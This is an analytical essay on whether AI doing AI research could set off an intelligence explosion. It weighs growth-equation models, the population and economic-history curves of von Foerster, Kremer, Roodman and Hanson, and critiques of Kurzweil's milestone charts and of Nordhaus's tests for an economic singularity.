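# Whether accelerating research productivity could trigger a rapid transition to superintelligence

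## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Some forecasters expect the process to end in superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The forecast builds on the more general idea that knowledge helps produce more knowledge. Few people dispute that this happens to some degree. The disagreement is about how strong the effect is and whether it must lead to sudden progress.

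The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers", and the statistician I. J. Good had a first version of the explosion argument by 1959, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The popular name, the singularity, came later and has caused confusion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers found people using the word for any ever-faster change with unpredictable results, for Good's self-improving machines in particular, and for speed and intelligence going to infinity.

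People still use the word "singularity" in different ways, so those who agree that it has begun may be agreeing on very little. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, and Elon Musk posted much the same on X. TechSpot (2026) reported that the payments company Stripe had told its investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman means a gradual change that begins while people are still in control. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word, meant an unmistakable break.

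### Three claims that travel together

The simplest claim is that innovation cycles are getting shorter. *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, notes that OpenAI followed one release of its coding system Codex with a much stronger one in under two months, when gaps of six months or a year had been common. The post then extrapolates to a new update every month. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, instead reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months. The task figure is better evidence, because a company that releases updates twice as often makes no faster progress if each update improves the product half as much.

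A separate claim is that cycles shorten because knowledge speeds up the making of further knowledge. Cycles can shorten for other reasons, such as more money, researchers or chips. They can also lengthen even when this feedback is real, if each discovery makes the search for the next a little easier but the remaining discoveries are much harder to find.

The boldest claim is that the loop will move faster than humans can make decisions and end in superintelligence. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI research to be automated end to end, with a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" beyond that. He puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That forecast is about closing the loop, so someone could accept it and still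 doubt that the closed loop would accelerate for long.

Outrunning human decisions is also different from reaching superintelligence. If AI merely made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive every year, and governments might fail to keep up even though the growth curve kept the same shape. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this example to warn against equating danger with mathematically explosive growth. Conversely, a slow process could reach superintelligence and still leave people decades to prepare.

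In Anthropic's own scenarios, some of the claims can hold without the others. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, efficiency gains compound while humans still choose the research directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their successors by themselves. Anthropic thinks its evidence favours the second, which would mean shorter cycles and a real feedback loop that still includes people. It reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. The Marginal Revolution post lists similar constraints: legal approval, marketing plans, safety testing, and the cost of energy and computing power.

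### Good's argument and the step it lacks

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the classic form of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

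"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the premises establish only that the machine is a better designer than any human, and a better designer need not produce a proportionally better design. Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption.

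He also gives an example of how the thesis could fail. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, that gain yields 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good said, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

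Chalmers still thinks the argument works, because it requires much less than the full thesis. Proportionality has to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many steps as superintelligence requires (he suggests a hundred as an illustration). The argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Any self-amplifying ability, such as programming skill, would be enough, provided the abilities people care about increase with it.

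Much of the current disagreement is about that proviso. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains owe much to training on tasks whose answers a program can check, especially coding and mathematics, and that such gains may not carry over to the rest of research. He cites a test from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The agents handled the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. A test of one generation of models is poor evidence about the next, but this one suggests that "better at AI research" covers several abilities, which can improve at different speeds.

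### One equation and its three regimes

The proportionality question has a compact mathematical form, which Ord describes as a common starting point for models of AI improving AI:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

Here A is the level a technology has reached on some chosen measure, and k is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent p determines how strongly the current level affects further improvement. If A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^p.

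Going from 2 to 4 is twice the distance of going from 1 to 2. With p = 1, the rate of improvement has also doubled by the start of the second doubling, so the second doubling takes as long as the first. With p = 0.5, the rate has risen only by a factor of 1.41, and the second doubling takes 1.41 times as long. With p = 1.5, the rate has risen by a factor of 2.83, and the second doubling takes only 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

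The table starts all three cases at A = 1 and sets k in each so that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | p = 0.5 (months) | p = 1 (months) | p = 1.5 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 to 16 | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 16 to 32 | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| 32 to 64 | 68 | 12 | 2.1 |
| Total, 1 to 64 | 203 | 72 | 36 |

A roughly thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 75 years if p = 0.5, ten years if p = 1, and three years and four months if p = 1.5.

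With p = 1, growth is exponential, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate rises, so that doubling times shrink. In the p = 1.5 column, they shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Growth like this, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date, is called singular.

Every p above 1 gives singular growth under this equation, but other kinds of growth can have ever-shrinking doubling times without reaching a singularity. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on. Its doubling times shrink for ever, yet its value is finite on every date. Growth of this kind follows from equations only slightly stronger than p = 1, such as one in which the rate of improvement is proportional to A times the logarithm of A.

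"Accelerating" can refer to absolute or relative growth. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines absolute growth as the amount added per year and relative growth as the percentage added per year. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, so relative growth falls, but the amount added each month keeps rising. The curve therefore bends upwards and can look explosive even as the relative rate falls.

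The value of p also depends on the measure. Chess programs have gained a roughly steady number of points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and Ord points out that the same history is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. So the same progress can have p = 0 on one reasonable scale and p = 1 on another. Singular growth is harder to remove by changing the scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

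### What infinity in a formula means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. If an equation reaches infinity in month 41, some factor it leaves out must make it inaccurate before then.

Exponential growth already has this problem in a milder form. Animals with plenty of food multiply exponentially at first because the effect of crowding is negligible. But that effect grows with the square of the population and eventually stops the growth. The full curve is S-shaped, and an exponential describes only its lower part well. For AI, the neglected term might be limits on chips, training data, or the time experiments take.

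A singular formula can still be useful. It might accurately describe a thousandfold rise before it fails, and a thousandfold rise could be all that matters. But its most dramatic predictions come just before it reaches infinity, where it deserves the least trust. Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. All the growth beyond the thousandfold mark happens in about the last three days.

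Sometimes the infinity comes from the measure, and nothing remarkable happens. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100 per cent reliability on some set of tasks. The system may still be poor at other tasks.

### Phase transitions

Stripe's leaders wrote in a letter that they had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", including the creation of new firms, and had decided to take "the phase change" seriously. *The silicon god delusion* quotes the letter with some derision. The term has a stricter meaning in physics, where a phase transition is a change of behaviour that sets in when some quantity crosses a critical value. For example, water cooled from 10°C to 5°C stays liquid, but it freezes when cooled below 0°C.

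A smooth exponential contains no such point. If A doubles every year, the curve from year five onwards is the curve from year zero with every value multiplied by 32. The "knee" where the line seems to shoot upwards depends on the height of the chart, and extending the vertical axis moves it to the right. Even a change of pace need not be a transition in this sense. If doubling times fell from twelve months to six and stayed there, k would double but p would still be 1.

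Each doubling takes longer than the last if p is below 1 and less time if p is above 1, in which case the formula goes to infinity by a fixed date. This threshold corresponds to a date in history only if p itself crosses 1. Forecasters who expect a transition are in effect predicting that it will, as AI labour replaces human labour in research.

Crossing p = 1 could also be hard to detect, because a few years of noisy data would not distinguish a value slightly above 1 from one slightly below. If p = 1.05 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 11.6 and 11.2 months, and growth reaches infinity after 29 years. If p = 0.95, the next two take 12.4 and 12.9 months.

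Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, model inventions in general, assuming that new inventions combine old ones and that old ones gradually drop out of use. If each new invention combines m earlier ones, and g measures how quickly old ones lose their usefulness, the number of inventions follows the growth equation with p = m × (1 − g). When each invention combines two earlier ones, the critical boundary is therefore at g = one half, and growth is singular below it but not above it.

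The result depends on a long memory, in which very old inventions are still occasionally used. When Solé and colleagues instead let an invention's usefulness decay exponentially with age, the singularity disappeared. The number of inventions at first seemed to be heading for infinity, but then settled into growing by a constant amount each year. The model is a thought experiment that Solé and colleagues did not fit to patent records, and it counts inventions without weighting them by importance. Still, it shows that growth can look singular early on and later become linear without reaching any physical limit.

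### What evidence would bear on each claim

Testing whether cycles are shortening requires the date of each improvement and its size, measured on a fixed scale. Release dates alone are nearly useless for this. It also matters whether the whole cycle has shortened or only one stage, such as writing code.

Testing the claim that knowledge speeds up further knowledge requires comparing research output with effort. Research productivity is the proportional improvement in a technology per unit of research effort. If a field advances at a steady 10 per cent a year while its workforce doubles every decade, its research productivity is falling. Economists have found that pattern in many fields. For AI, the evidence would have to separate the contribution of AI tools from that of extra staff and computing power. AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to publish estimates of that kind.

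The claim about superintelligence needs the most evidence, because it concerns a long stretch of growth that nobody has yet observed. Thorstad argues that its advocates must show that growth is fast now and will stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. Ord adds that, unless the form of the equation is already known, no measurement over a limited range can establish that a singularity is coming or rule it out, since returns that are weak at one level could become strong at another. He would count a measured p above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity, and would also want to know whether p is rising or falling and how far the time per cycle can shrink. Judging whether the loop would outrun human decisions also requires measuring how long companies and governments take to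 notice a new capability, agree on a response and carry it out.

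## 1960 to 2020: Growth curves that pointed to a singularity, and the case against them

### The doomsday equation

Long before anyone could measure AI progress, researchers looked for singular growth in human history, and they found it first in population. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

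population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is almost 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left before late 2026, so the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The formula gives a doubling time of 33 years in 1960, five and a half years in 2016, and about five months at the end of 2025. Its typical error over two thousand years was 7 per cent.

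Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that because people communicate, a larger human population might form a more effective coalition against nature. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with population, and estimated from the data that it rose almost in proportion, which corresponds to p = 2 in the growth equation. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits them with being the first to notice how well such an equation fits the long-run record of human population.

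The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen tells Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. The table compares the formula with the actual population. The figures up to 2025 are World Bank estimates from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026), and the last figure comes from DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

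| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's figures for world population were slightly too low. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Actual population fell below the formula's figure in 1993, and the formula soon became useless. Its margin of error doesn't explain the failure, because moving doomsday to 2032 and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives about 27 billion people in 2025.

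But population growth had stopped accelerating long before 1993. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) estimates that growth peaked at 2.3 per cent a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9 per cent. In 1987, when population was still above the formula's prediction, the formula required growth of 2.5 per cent a year, but the actual rate was 1.8 per cent. Anyone who checked only the population total would therefore have thought the formula sound for about thirty years after the acceleration ended, although the growth rate had fallen below the required rate much earlier.

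The acceleration stopped because richer and better-educated parents had fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. Better technology still kept more people alive. According to Roodman, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Cohen objects that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the formula but less so of the paper, which discussed how a society might hold its population steady and estimated that this would mean roughly halving the birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the whole paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected social or ecological limits to act well before the date.

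### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) replaced von Foerster's loose idea of a coalition against nature with a mechanism in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas support a larger population.

His simplest model has two parts. Land is fixed, so for most of history a growing population drove income per person back down towards subsistence, and better technology led to more people instead of richer people. If land receives a third of total income, each 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. The other part concerns invention. Every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow at twice the percentage rate. Put together:

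growth rate of technology = g × population

growth rate of population = 3 × g × population

Here g is research productivity per person. The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's curve again.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. In these estimates, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, growing by 0.0045 per cent a year. By AD 1 there were 170 million, growing by 0.06 per cent, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 per cent. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth. The result was nearly the same when he excluded data from before 200 BC. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values equivalent to p between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he stopped at 1960.

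Two quantities that both rise for ten thousand years will correlate whatever the cause, so Kremer also looked for places where the mechanism should have produced different outcomes. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead by the time Columbus restored contact.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
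|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island died out. Kremer calculates that chance alone would put the four inhabited regions in the right order one time in 24. The match is suggestive, but the sample is only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

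The long series has problems too. The figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology rather than censuses. Kremer acknowledges that whoever compiled them may have had a theory in mind, though he thinks that theory would have biased the results against his own. A single law also may not fit the whole period. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko fits data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was roughly exponential at first, with a doubling time of about two thousand years, and became singular in form only around 1700. His extrapolated singularity falls in 2030, close to von Foerster's, but it rests on three centuries of acceleration rather than twenty.

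In one of Kremer's extensions, each person adds a fixed amount to technology, so each discovery is a smaller percentage gain than the last and research productivity falls forever. The population growth rate still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the curve still goes to infinity, because better technology keeps adding inventors. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion if discoveries increase the number of researchers.

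That dependence failed in the twentieth century. Ideas continued to increase wealth, but greater wealth no longer led to more people who could have ideas. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, since in it people have fewer children as they get richer once their income passes a certain level.

Roodman asked whether economic output, which can grow without more people, also shows the explosion. He modelled world output with random shocks, such as a plague or a change of climate that might delay an invention by centuries, and fitted the model to estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards. His result corresponds to p = 1.55. The fit is good, with most observations near the middle of the range the model gives for them. In the model's projections, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about one in 10^69.

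A probability that small is conditional on the equation holding indefinitely, and von Foerster's equation had the same form and also fit closely. Roodman notes that infinite output would break the laws of physics. He takes the projection to mean that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and he counts collapse among the possibilities. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no sustained acceleration, and he considers this steadiness the real puzzle. In his model, steady growth almost never occurs if every input to production, including technology, grows by reinvestment. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. But the two hundred years of data from the richest economies are also better than any data from the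 Bronze Age, and they show no acceleration toward a singularity.

### Hanson's separate eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted the same kind of history with curves that have no singularity. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the growth of world output into three exponential eras, with doubling times of about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry.

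This is the most literal reading of economic history as a series of phase transitions. Within each era p = 1, and between eras the pace jumps, by a factor of nearly 280 the first time and 60 the second. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) attributes the abrupt start of farming to its replacing hunting. Industry worked alongside farming, so the later transition was smoother.

Such a jump can appear without anything crossing a critical value. Roodman points out that in the simplest version of the model, all the growth processes are present from the start, but the faster ones are at first too small to notice. Suppose a farming economy doubles every 900 years and contains an industrial sector that is a thousandth of its size and doubles every 15 years. For a century, almost nothing seems to happen. Industry equals farming after about 150 years, and it takes only about 90 years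 to go from a ninth of the total to eight ninths. A historian would see a revolution, although neither growth rate ever changed. Aggregate statistics could therefore look normal until shortly before a new era, while anyone who measured the fast-growing sector separately would see it coming.

If the next jump were another factor of 60, the world economy would double every three months. With a factor of 280, it would double about every three weeks. Hanson's forecasts varied widely. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, suggested a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. His later version has doubling times of days. A separate model, in Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, derives fast growth from the supply and demand for investment and puts it roughly 150 years away. Two past transitions are too few to settle the date or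 size of a third, which Hanson says they suggest only weakly.

Even the exponential shape inside an era is open to dispute. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain, grows by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, which means p = 0. For the distant past he gets a series of straight lines, with a larger yearly increment after each break. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that the additive model also does better in a statistical test that starts out biased against it. Hanson's jumps could be consistent with these results, since a break between two straight lines is still a change of pace, but the results make self-accelerating growth harder to find in modern economies.

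The same few dozen numbers fit a smooth explosion, a series of exponentials and, at least for productivity, a series of straight lines. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving, which employed Roodman when it was called Open Philanthropy, notes that growth has sped up greatly over history and has been roughly constant since 1900. It argues that even people who distrust detailed explanations of both facts should give some probability to another acceleration. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than a predicted date for a singularity.

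### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil extended the argument from people and output to technology in general, and then to the whole history of life. He proposed his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it in a 2001 essay. According to the law, each stage of any evolutionary process, including biological evolution and technology, produces better methods that the next stage uses, so the next stage arrives sooner. DNA took billions of years to lead to animals with large brains, while people with writing and mathematics needed only a few thousand years to build computers.

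His best-known evidence is a chart of milestones. They run from the origin of life and the first cells with a nucleus, through *Homo sapiens*, farming and printing, to the telephone and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, as the gaps shrink from billions of years to a decade or two.

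Kurzweil recognized that each technology follows an S-curve, with growth flattening as it approaches its limits. He argued that pressure to get past those limits leads to a successor, which starts a new S-curve where the old one levels off. His main example was computing, where he counted five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors, and integrated circuits. Across all five, the time it took for the computing power per dollar to double fell from three years early in the twentieth century to two years around 1960 and one year by 2001.

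Kurzweil, who made the word "singularity" famous, expected double-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that growth would stay finite but would look like a rupture to people living through it. He expected that rupture in about 2045.

Ord places Kurzweil with Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec in an early line of computer scientists who wrote down equations for AI progress. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil assumes that the power of computers is proportional to our knowledge of how to build them, and that computers add to this knowledge in proportion to their power. This is the case p = 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth. The second exponential comes from his observation that spending on computing also grows exponentially. With more machines at work every year, the growth rate of knowledge rises as well.

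In this model, the feedback from existing knowledge to new knowledge produces steady growth, and rising spending produces the acceleration. If spending levelled off, doubling times would stop shrinking. So Kurzweil's record of accelerating improvement in computing, even if every data point is right, doesn't show that knowledge accelerates itself, because a p = 1 process with an ever larger budget would produce the same record.

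Ray Kurzweil's most quoted number is his estimate that the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This follows if the rate of progress doubles every ten years and each decade is counted at its final rate: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. Counting continuously gives about 14,800. Both calculations require only ordinary exponential growth, and both depend entirely on the ten-year doubling, for which the milestone chart is the main support.

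### Who picks the milestones

The chart's weakness is that someone had to choose the milestones. François Meyer had already argued in 1947 that evolution was accelerating, and Roodman notes that Meyer's evidence from human history was just four dates, 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between these dates shrink, but they would shrink less if Meyer had added the spread of iron or the fall of Rome.

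Choosing milestones after the fact tends to make progress appear to accelerate, because people know more about recent events and divide them more finely. A list might include the personal computer and the World Wide Web as separate entries, though they are fifteen years apart, but have a single entry for the control of fire, which may have involved hundreds of separate discoveries over several hundred thousand years. We also can't yet tell which recent events will matter. Someone compiling the list in the year 5000 might well combine everything from the telegraph to the smartphone into one entry.

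The logarithmic axes then turn this bias into a straight line. Suppose a historian remembers three events for every factor of ten in age: three from between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago, three from between 1 billion and 100 million, and so on down to last year. If the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each gap is 54 per cent of the age of the event that opens it, and the points form a perfectly straight line when plotted Kurzweil's way. The line reflects how the historian remembers events, so a historian with the same habits in 1500 would have drawn the same line converging on 1500.

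These axes straighten almost any list of events that crowds towards the present. A list with one event per century gives a flat line, which nobody would mistake for acceleration. The axes also make errors look small. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, a gap that is wrong by a factor of two moves its point by only 3 per cent of the axis. On Roodman's chart of world output, which uses similar axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle ripples.

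Von Foerster's population data are less open to selection bias than a list of milestones, since nobody picks which people to count. He and his colleagues calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have dated doomsday from the evidence available to them. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of 2026, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. A similar test of a milestone list would need entries chosen in Charlemagne's day, and no such list exists.

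Kurzweil replied that he hadn't picked the milestones himself. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points scattered around the same line. This answers the charge of cherry-picking but does little to address the problem of hindsight, because the compilers were all looking back from about the same date and had learnt from much the same textbooks.

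The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected many of these lists, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them. In a 2002 paper, he assumed that all milestones are equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore meant a larger change. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the results and preferred the S-curve, which was steepest at about the time he was writing. This implied that the rate of change had peaked and would soon decline.

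Modis's forecast has the same weakness as the data. It relies on hindsight and on an assumption, which nobody can check, that the milestones are equally important. It also led him to the odd conclusion that the universe is about halfway through its life. Still, two people used largely the same milestones, and one found endless acceleration while the other found an imminent slowdown, so the milestones can't show which forecast is right.

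The date of the break is just as flexible. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, proposes that the singularity has already happened and was the industrial revolution. In Shalizi's account, it made technology impossible to predict, overturned daily life, shrank distances, and was over by the end of 1918. The post is partly a joke, but people in 1918 had lived through the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft and radio, so a chart of milestones drawn then would have looked alarming.

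### S-curves and their successors

*Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) attacks the habit of extrapolating exponential growth to its logical conclusion. The usual reason for this objection is that apparently exponential growth may be the start of an S-curve. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling a technology has reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is 1 per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling, and at 10 per cent it is 10 per cent slower. Few historical series are accurate enough to reveal such a small difference, so a technology that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling can double six or seven times before anyone has much chance of telling its S-curve from an exponential.

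Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, so his case depends on a new technology taking over when the old one levels off. But a chain of S-curves can produce many kinds of growth. If a new technology arrives every ten years and each has ten times the ceiling of the last, the overall trend is exponential. If each ceiling is higher by only a fixed amount, the trend is a straight line. If the gaps between arrivals grow longer, progress can slow even though every technology gets a successor. The forecast therefore requires assumptions about the size and timing of each step, in addition to the claim that a successor will arrive.

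Kurzweil's simplest reply is that in computing, the trend continued each time a new technology replaced an old one. Updated versions of his chart now cover about 120 years, and the latest seven points on one of them are all graphics processors from Nvidia, the chip-maker that supplies much of the AI industry. This is strong evidence about one quantity, the amount of computation a dollar buys. He adds that the physical limits of computation are so far above present machines that they won't matter for decades.

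Kurzweil made a more general reply in 2011, after Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the singularity was not near. Allen thought that intelligence gets harder to understand as research goes deeper, which would slow progress however fast the hardware became. Kurzweil compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the pressure of the whole gas follows simple laws, and thousands of unpredictable projects can likewise add up to a predictable trend. The comparison explains why a trend might be smooth, but not why it should continue. The gas laws rest on a tested theory, which the technology trend lacks, and even they fail at known points, such as when the gas condenses into a liquid.

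His forecasts outside computing give some idea of how far the law extends. In 2009 he claimed that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, notes that this doesn't seem to have happened. His newer forecast, made in 2024, is that by 2029 a diligent person will gain back a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. Medicine uses a great deal of computing, and computing has improved about as quickly as he predicted, so the failure suggests that an input can improve exponentially while the output improves much more slowly.

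### Faster adoption

Another set of figures seems to show acceleration without relying on anyone's choice of milestones. Kurzweil counted the years each technology took from its invention to reach a quarter of the American population. Electricity took 46 years, the telephone 35, radio 31, television 26, the personal computer 16, the mobile phone 13 and the web 7.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the same question with much better data in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries and estimated how long each country took to start using each one after its invention. The delay averaged 45 years but varied widely, and newer technologies did arrive sooner. Delays shortened throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers or modern globalisation.

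Adoption has become faster, but this doesn't imply that people are discovering things faster. The web spread quickly because it ran on telephone lines and personal computers that people already had, whereas the telephone had needed a new network of wires. Higher incomes, better transport and mass advertising also speed up adoption.

Faster adoption is easy to mistake for faster invention, because new technologies arrive more often while delays are falling. Suppose that inventors produce one major technology every year for a century, and that the delay before people use it falls steadily from 50 years to 10. The hundred technologies then reach users over 60 years. People see about 1.7 arrivals a year and conclude that invention has sped up, although its pace hasn't changed. The effect is temporary, because delays can't fall below zero. Once they stop falling, arrivals drop back to one a year.

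Early arrival also doesn't mean wide use. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they first get a new technology, while the gap in how intensively they use it has widened. If AI reached a record number of users in record time, that would be evidence that it is cheap to distribute, but very little evidence of how fast researchers improve the models.

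### Nordhaus's tests

If an economic singularity were approaching, the economy should show signs of it beforehand. The economist William Nordhaus worked out what those signs would be in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. He starts from the fact that computing gets cheaper very quickly but makes up only a small part of the economy. Whether it can speed up growth in the rest of the economy depends on how easily information can replace other things.

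On the consumer side, suppose the price of information goods halves. If people then buy more than twice as much, information's share of spending rises, and the whole economy's growth rate moves towards that of its fastest sector. If they buy less than twice as much, the share falls, and the economy depends more and more on slow sectors such as haircuts and nursing, a drag that economists call Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus found that American spending tends to follow the second pattern. Products whose relative prices fall fastest don't generally take a growing share of spending.

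A singularity could also arise from the production side of the economy. If computers and software can replace workers easily enough, businesses keep adding them as they get cheaper. Capital's share of national income rises towards 100 per cent, and growth speeds up without limit, even if technology improves only at a steady rate. Nordhaus looked for signs of this: accelerating productivity and wages, more capital per unit of output, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock.

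Most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth had slowed instead of accelerating, wages had not risen sharply, and the ratio of capital to output was not rising as the theory requires. The two shares had risen, but capital's share was rising so slowly that, at its recent pace, it would take about a century to reach the region where growth explodes. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

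These are better tests than any milestone chart, because Nordhaus derived the predictions first and any of them could have failed. But his data come from before AI systems could do much of the work of programmers or researchers, and such systems might change the ease of substitution. Also, if Hanson's picture is right, a small, fast-growing sector might not show up in national statistics until late in the process. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that a general acceleration was already under way by the 2010s, but much weaker evidence against a future one.

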